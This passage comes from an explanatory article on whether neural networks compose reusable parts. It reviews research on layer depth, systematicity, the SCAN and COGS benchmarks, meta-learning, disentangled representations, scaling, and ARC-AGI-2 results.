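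Ensemble averaging predicts an exponent of 1. In a model with L layers, each layer contributes an error proportional to 1/L. Independent errors partly cancel, so their sum grows with the square root of their number, giving a total error of about √L × 1/L = 1/√L. Near its minimum, the loss increases with the square of this error, so the added loss is proportional to 1/L.

For a smooth path, the error of each step falls faster, as 1/L². The same calculation gives a total error of L^(−3/2) and an exponent of 3, far outside the measured range. Liu and colleagues checked both predictions by training small residual networks to imitate one with 128 layers. The exponent was close to 1 when the imitated network's layers were independent, and could reach 3 when they were identical, which produces a smooth path.

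The exponent reached 3 only after enough training and stayed close to 1 in networks that had not finished learning. Sharply peaked output probabilities slowed learning. The measured exponent therefore can't rule out a smooth path in language models whose training is incomplete, and the case against a smooth path also depends on successive layers having unrelated directions. The experiments did not include a task with a known hierarchy of parts. They show that averaging can produce the observed pattern, but the researchers acknowledge that another mechanism might produce it too.

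### What averages can hide

The studies of depth and the traced example about Dallas conflict less than they seem to. Csordás and colleagues find that the first half of a model's layers probably does build on earlier results, which in Llama 3.1 70B means 40 layers. Composition needs far fewer, since a tree that combines 20 inputs in pairs has five levels, and a three-hop question needs three lookups in sequence.

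Liu and colleagues allow for a weaker kind of composition, in which groups of layers have different jobs and the layers within a group average out each other's errors. Their example is Pythia 12B, which completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". They scrambled the input for "The Space Needle" so that the model failed, then restored one internal vector at a time from a normal run. Restoring a vector from either of two separate groups of layers brought the answer back. The earlier group seems to retrieve facts about the Space Needle, and the later one to select the city. Adding layers to such a model could make each group more accurate without adding a new step.

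Averages can also hide rare computations. Suppose one token in every thousand requires a deep chain of steps, and extra layers make the correct token 20 times more likely there. This reduces the average loss by only 0.003. The loss formula has an average error of 0.4 per cent, or 0.01 for a loss of 2.5, so nobody could detect such an improvement in the fit. Those few tokens might include the answers to the hardest questions. Csordás and colleagues anticipated this in their skipping experiments by recording each layer's largest effect instead of its average, but with ten problems they could easily have missed a rare use of the later layers.

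Mathematics may be one such case. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Andrey Gromov and others, who found that removing half of a model's layers had little effect on a broad test of knowledge but a substantial effect on mathematics. Csordás and colleagues also trained small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, and these used more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger in a design that shares weights between layers, like the one that solved the two-hop problem. Fine-tuning an existing Llama model mostly failed to produce it. General language models may therefore make shallow use of their depth partly because of what they learn first, and not only because of the transformer design.

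Another limitation is that most detailed measurements of how models use their depth come from open models with between 400 million and 70 billion parameters, while the best two- and three-hop results come from commercial models whose layers outsiders can't inspect. The commercial models may use their depth differently, or may simply have stored more facts in the layers where a second step needs them.

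Models can avoid these limits on longer problems by writing out their reasoning, because a written "Texas" enters the network again at the first layer, below the layers that store facts about states. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measured the length of task, in human working time, that models can complete at a 50% success rate without written reasoning. That length has been doubling about half as fast as in an earlier study of software tasks with written reasoning, where it doubled every 182 days. Redwood Research attributes most of the gains since GPT-4 to written reasoning. Much of the recent progress on hard problems is therefore weak evidence of how many steps a model can compose within its layers.

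## Handling new combinations of familiar parts

If a network builds its answers from reusable parts, it should also handle combinations of those parts that were absent from its training data. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. They can test for it using only the network's answers, so the tests offer some evidence even about commercial models whose internals outsiders can't inspect.

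A test of compositional generalisation deliberately leaves particular combinations out of the training data. For example, the training pictures might show red squares, red circles and blue circles, and the test pictures blue squares. A network with one feature for "blue" and another for "square" has the parts it needs to recognise them, but a network that has learned each combination as a separate pattern doesn't, however well it does on new pictures of red squares. This makes the test stronger than measuring ordinary accuracy on new examples, which usually come from the same source as the training data and closely resemble it.

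### Systematicity

The test comes from a debate about the human mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that thoughts have parts, as sentences do. Their main evidence is that nobody understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John". They call this property systematicity. Someone who memorises a phrase book can learn one line without knowing how to say the next, but native speakers never have such gaps. The obvious explanation is that the two thoughts have the same parts, arranged differently.

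Fodor and Pylyshyn doubted that neural networks could explain why people who understand "John loves Mary" also understand "Mary loves John". A network might have one unit for "John as the person who loves" and another for "John as the person who is loved". If nothing connects the two units, the network can learn one sentence without the other. In terms of the compositional argument, it has failed to reuse its representation of John.

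Their claim is narrower than many later summaries suggest. They accepted that a network could implement a system of symbols with parts. They objected that minds are systematic as a rule, whereas the design of a network allows any pattern of gaps in what it can do. A network that passes a test of systematicity after suitable training therefore doesn't refute their claim, but it is important evidence about whether trained networks generalise in this way.

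They also distinguished systematicity from productivity, the capacity to understand sentences of unlimited length and complexity. Productivity has proved harder for networks.

### The SCAN commands

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested the idea with SCAN, a set of commands in simplified English, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left" means turn left and jump, "jump thrice" means jump three times, and "jump left after walk twice" means walk, walk, turn left, jump. SCAN uses 13 words and six actions.

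The grammar allows 20,910 commands. Of these, 102 contain neither "and" nor "after". The other 20,808 (2 × 102²) each join two of those 102 with one of these words.

Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time using the same weights for each word. They tried 180 combinations of settings and divided the commands into training and test sets in several ways. The table gives the best average accuracy for each division.

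| Training commands | Test commands | Best accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A random 80 per cent | The other 20 per cent | 99.8 |
| All commands without "turn left", plus "turn left" alone | Longer commands that contain "turn left" | 90.3 |
| Commands that take up to 22 actions | Commands that take 24 to 48 actions | 20.8 |
| All commands without "jump", plus "jump" alone | Longer commands that contain "jump" | 1.2 |

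The top row shows excellent results on new commands, but those commands were built from familiar parts. Even when Lake and Baroni trained a network on just 2 per cent of the commands, every short command used to build the test commands also appeared in the training set, about eight times on average. A network could do well by memorising 102 short phrases and learning how to join two of them. This is a kind of composition, but it doesn't require the network to learn how "twice" modifies a verb.

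The "jump" division does require the network to combine familiar parts in new ways. Its training included "walk twice", "run twice" and "look twice", but "jump" only by itself, in about a tenth of all training steps. The network then failed on nearly all of the 7,706 longer commands containing "jump".

The network did much better with "turn left" because the action of turning left also appears in the answers to other commands, such as "walk left". It had therefore been trained to produce that action in many contexts, whereas it had been trained to produce a jump only in isolation. The network's internal vectors reflect this difference. On a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction, the vector for "run" had a similarity of 0.73 to the one for "look" and 0.65 to the one for "walk". The nearest neighbour of "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had not learned that jumping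 is similar to running, so what it had learned about running twice didn't carry over to jumping.

When the training data included eight different longer "jump" commands, the best network got 38.3 per cent of the rest right. This rose to 77.8 per cent with 16 commands and 88.4 per cent with 32. A learner that had extracted a rule for "twice" would need none of these examples. The gradual improvement suggests that the network applies some of what it learns about one verb to others, but much less efficiently than the argument about reuse implies.

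The errors on "turn left" are also ones a person seems unlikely to make. One typical network correctly handled "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

Lake and Baroni found a similar weakness in a small translation experiment. They trained a network to translate "I am daxy" into French as "je suis daxiste", repeating the sentence 1,000 times. The network then translated only one of eight simple variations correctly, though it had seen each construction with an average of about 22 other adjectives or similar words. It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 constructions.

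The "jump" test is arguably unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" belongs with "walk" and "run". People assume it does because they already know English, or because they expect new words to behave like old ones. Lake and Baroni partly accept this, which is why they tried adding composed examples. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018), a response to their paper, argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation.

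In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), the original group designed a test that avoids the problem. It withholds arrangements such as "jump around right" from training, even though each word appears in many other training commands. According to the summary in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably better under these conditions, but the researchers still concluded that the networks had not learned compositionally. Convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones, though their errors were unsystematic, which suggests that they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

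### Practice on many small languages

Networks can learn to pass the "jump" test if their training gives them practice at this kind of generalisation. Lake and Baroni (2023) showed this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, using a small transformer of about 1.4 million parameters and a method they call meta-learning for compositionality.

The network was trained on 100,000 episodes, each with its own randomly generated grammar, rather than on one language with fixed meanings, as is usual. In one of these languages, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green one and "lug" a blue one. "Dax fep" means three red circles, so "fep" triples whatever comes before it. "Dax kiki lug" means a blue circle then a red one, so "kiki" reverses the order. In each episode the network received up to 14 examples of commands with their answers, and had to answer new commands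 in the same language. Memorising the meaning of "fep" was useless because it might mean red in the next episode. The network had to work out the meanings from the examples each time, and learn a general way of combining them.

The researchers gave 25 people the same kind of task with a language that neither they nor the network had seen before. People's answers followed the rules in 80.7 per cent of cases, and the network's in 82.4 per cent. When the answer was longer than any in the examples, the figures were 72.5 and 77.8 per cent. The network also made some of the same mistakes as people, such as treating every word as the name of a colour, but this is less surprising because its training answers deliberately included such mistakes.

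For SCAN, the researchers used a simpler version of the method that keeps the original words but shuffles their meanings between episodes. They also tried it on COGS, a set of English sentences with formal descriptions of their meanings. COGS tests mostly involve a familiar word in a new role, such as "hedgehog" as the object of a verb when the training sentences used it only as a subject. These are the percentages of wrong answers:

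| Test | Ordinary training | Meta-learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SCAN, random division | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| SCAN, new combinations with "jump" | 99.27 | 0.22 |
| SCAN, new combinations with "around right" | 51.13 | 0.04 |
| SCAN, new combinations with "opposite right" | 100.00 | 0.06 |
| COGS, familiar words in new roles | 6.08 | 0.87 |

Both columns use the same transformer design, so the gain comes from the training. The ordinary column shows that replacing recurrent networks with a transformer barely helped on "jump".

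Language models had a similar limitation on the two-hop questions, where a model could use a fact as the second step of an inference only if it had practised using it that way. In both cases, ordinary training tied the network's knowledge to the context in which it had learned it. Shuffling the meanings breaks that tie, because the network has to apply the same procedure to whatever meaning a word has in the current episode.

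The method in effect taught the network one kind of recombination. The network still had error rates of 100 per cent on longer action sequences in SCAN and on three kinds of new sentence structure in COGS. Lake and Baroni conclude that the method works when a new episode as a whole resembles the training episodes, even if the question is unlike the examples within that episode.

This is strong evidence that a standard network can be systematic, but much weaker evidence that networks become systematic without special practice. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* similarly reports that a network trained on many related tasks could handle combinations of colours and animals that were missing from the examples in its input. Large language models may get some of this practice from ordinary text, which constantly introduces new names and terms, then uses them in new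 sentences.

### A separate variable for each property

Another approach is to give the network a disentangled representation, in which each property of the input has its own internal variable. For a picture of a shape, one variable might encode the shape's size and another its position, so changing the size changes only the first variable. Bengio and others expected such representations to make later learning easier. Recombining properties should then only require setting each variable separately.

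Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that finding these variables without labels requires further assumptions about both the data and the learner.

A simple case shows why. Suppose pictures vary only in the size s and the height h of a shape, measured so that each follows a standard normal distribution independently of the other. Now define

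u = (s + h)/√2
v = (s − h)/√2

The variables u and v are also independent and normally distributed, and they determine the picture just as completely, but changing the size changes both. Learning from pictures alone therefore provides no basis for selecting s and h over u and v. By the theorem, any set of two or more independent factors has infinitely many such alternatives in which every new variable depends on every old one.

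Real data might still favour the natural variables, so Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 networks on seven sets of images, using six methods designed to produce disentangled representations. The choice of method explained only 37 per cent of the variation in how disentangled the representations were. Method and settings together explained 59 per cent, and the rest depended on the random numbers used in training. The researchers found no reliable way to pick out the good networks without labels.

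More disentangled representations also did not reliably reduce the number of labelled examples needed for a later task. Locatello and colleagues measured this by dividing the accuracy with 100 labelled examples by the accuracy with 10,000. This result counts somewhat against step 3 of the argument, since cleanly separated parts should be easy to learn from. But they point out that their networks rarely achieved good disentanglement, so better representations might have given a different result.

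Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, avoided that problem by giving one network a perfect representation. Most of their networks compressed a picture into a few numbers and then redrew it from those numbers. This one skipped the compression and received the true shape, size, rotation and position as separate inputs, so it only had to learn to draw the picture.

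They withheld combinations of properties at several levels of difficulty. In the easiest test, they divided the range of each of five properties into three parts, which gives 3^5 = 243 combinations, and withheld one. All the networks could redraw the missing pictures, whether or not their representations were disentangled. In a harder test, the training pictures contained squares on the left and other shapes everywhere, but no squares on the right. This removed a sixth of the pictures, and every network failed. Networks with entangled representations tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a different shape that had appeared there in training. The network with perfect inputs was no better at drawing the missing squares.

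The last result is the most important for the compositional argument. That network had separate variables for shape and position, the reusable parts one would hope for. But its training never required it to draw all shapes by the same procedure, so it could learn to draw squares on the left and other shapes on the right without learning to draw squares on the right. Success in the easy test probably came from similarity to nearby training pictures, as Montero and colleagues suggest. A network with the right parts can still fail on new combinations if its later layers don't combine those parts in a general way.

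These were small networks drawing simple shapes, and different designs may do better. *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation* (2024) reports that models representing each object separately can handle some of the withheld combinations.

### Depth with the number of parameters held constant

None of these experiments isolates the effect of depth, which is the source of composition in the original argument. Adding layers to a network normally adds parameters too, so a deeper model might do better only because it is larger. In *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023) separated the two by narrowing the feed-forward part of each layer as they added layers, which kept the total at 41, 134 or 374 million parameters. They trained the models on about 131 billion tokens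 of web text, then trained them further on four tests of compositional generalisation, including COGS.

Deeper models generally did better on the new combinations, but most of the benefit came from the first few layers. Accuracy stopped improving after four to six layers on COGS, and after two to four on a simplified version of COGS and a set of questions about American geography. These depths hardly changed with the size of the model.

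Deeper models also predicted ordinary text better, which might by itself explain their advantage. To check this, the researchers stopped training the deeper models early, when they predicted text no better than a fully trained shallower model. The deeper models still handled new combinations better, up to about six layers. They also did better when the researchers compared models at points where they fitted the COGS training distribution equally well.

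This is some of the cleanest evidence that depth itself helps networks combine familiar parts. It supports a modest version of the argument, in which a few layers of composition help and further layers add little. Measurements of effective depth in larger language models suggest something similar.

The benefit was mostly limited to familiar words in new roles. When COGS required new sentence structures, such as clauses nested more deeply than in training, even deep models of the largest size consistently failed. Adding layers therefore didn't enable the models to apply a grammatical rule repeatedly, though that is where one might most expect depth to help. Petty and colleagues suggest that using the same weights in every layer might help, because combining two phrases into a larger one is the same operation at every level.

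The largest model in this experiment is tiny by current standards, and the researchers tested it only after further training on each task. The results don't show how a much larger model would handle the same sentences when given examples in its prompt.

### Scale and coverage

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that scale improved compositional generalisation in a setting where they controlled every part of the task. This happened even though bigger networks have more capacity to memorise, as the random-label experiment showed.

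Their tasks combine modules, each of which is a matrix of weights. To create a task, they select up to K of M modules, multiply each by a number between 0.5 and 1, add them up, and use the result as the hidden layer of a small network:

y = Ω ReLU(z1Θ1x + z2Θ2x + ... + zKΘKx)

Here the Θs are the selected modules, the zs are their multipliers, and Ω is the same for all tasks. A separate, ordinary fully connected network must produce y from the input x and a description of the task. The researchers withheld some combinations of modules from its training and tested it on those.

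With 16 modules there are 560 ways to choose three, and with 32 there are 4,960. A network that memorised every combination would have to grow about ninefold when the number of modules doubled. Redhardt and colleagues prove that there is a compact solution in which the number of units grows only in proportion to the number of modules. In their experiments, larger networks trained on more combinations also worked on the withheld ones. The number of training combinations they needed grew more slowly than the total number of combinations.

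The form of the task description made little difference if the network was large enough. The researchers tried six forms of description, including a written instruction and a set of worked examples. When 16 modules were combined in groups of up to three, the networks accounted for 95 to 100 per cent of the variation in the correct answers to withheld tasks.

A simple linear formula could also recover the selected modules from the values in these networks' third layer, but it was less accurate for networks that generalised poorly. This held even when the description listed the modules directly, which gave every network perfectly separated parts. The networks that failed had lost that information in their deeper layers. Montero and colleagues' drawing network supports much the same conclusion. Both results can be true because supplying the parts doesn't guarantee success, but networks that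 succeed do seem to keep the parts available.

Scale alone was not enough. The training combinations also had to include every module, and no group of modules could appear only in isolation from the rest. Networks did worse when some modules were rare, but a few unusually common modules caused no problem.

This condition may explain why SCAN's "jump" test is hard. In training, "jump" occurs only by itself, so the commands don't show how it combines with other words. Redhardt and colleagues show that when modules in their artificial tasks are isolated in this way, different sets of modules can produce the same training data but different answers on the missing combinations, so no learner can be sure of the right answer from the data alone. SCAN's grammar is different, but the comparison supports the objection that its hardest test depends on an assumption people bring to it.

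Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, reached a related conclusion for images. The variety of combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of images. Greater variety led networks to represent each picture roughly as a sum of vectors, one for each concept. This makes recombination easy, because

blue square = blue circle + red square − red circle

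Uselis and colleagues prove that a network with an exact structure of this kind can generalise perfectly after seeing only two combinations for each value of a concept. For ten colours and ten shapes, that can mean 20 combinations out of 100. This clearly supports step 3's prediction that parts reduce the number of examples a network needs. However, the saving depends on the parts combining in a simple way inside the network, a requirement that step 3 leaves out.

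These findings are hard to apply to language models or large image networks because nobody knows the full list of parts in real data or which combinations the training data cover. Redhardt and colleagues acknowledge this, and say it is an open question when training is guaranteed to find the compact solution. But they found that image generators were better at drawing new scenes when a linear formula could recover the requested concepts from their internal values. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the pattern isn't limited to artificial tasks.

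### ARC-AGI-2

Until recently, the failures of the best language models also gave reason to doubt that neural networks could recombine what they had learned. In 2023, Nouha Dziri and colleagues reported that models did badly on tasks such as multiplying long numbers and solving logic puzzles, particularly as the number of steps grew, but those failures are now mainly of historical interest.

The change is easiest to see in ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that people can solve without special knowledge. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after a transformation, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Many puzzles combine several rules, or use a symbol whose meaning appears only in that puzzle, so recombining familiar ideas is a large part of the difficulty. In May 2025, François Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's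 o3 scored 3 per cent. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8 per cent, according to ARC Prize results quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

After a rise like this, no one can reasonably still claim that systems built on neural networks can't combine familiar operations in new ways. But the score is much weaker evidence that a network's layers do the combining, because these models reason at length in writing before they answer. A model can write down a possible rule, check it against the examples, reject it and try another, so no single pass through the network has to carry out more than a small part of the solution.

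Practice may also explain part of the improvement. An ARC puzzle, like one of Lake and Baroni's episodes, gives a few examples of an unknown rule and then a new question. A model trained on many such puzzles may have learned to recombine ideas in them without being able to do so elsewhere.

A test of how much composition happens within the layers would have to give the same models the same puzzles and make them answer immediately. The closest available results are from the two- and three-hop questions, where even strong models got many questions wrong without written steps.
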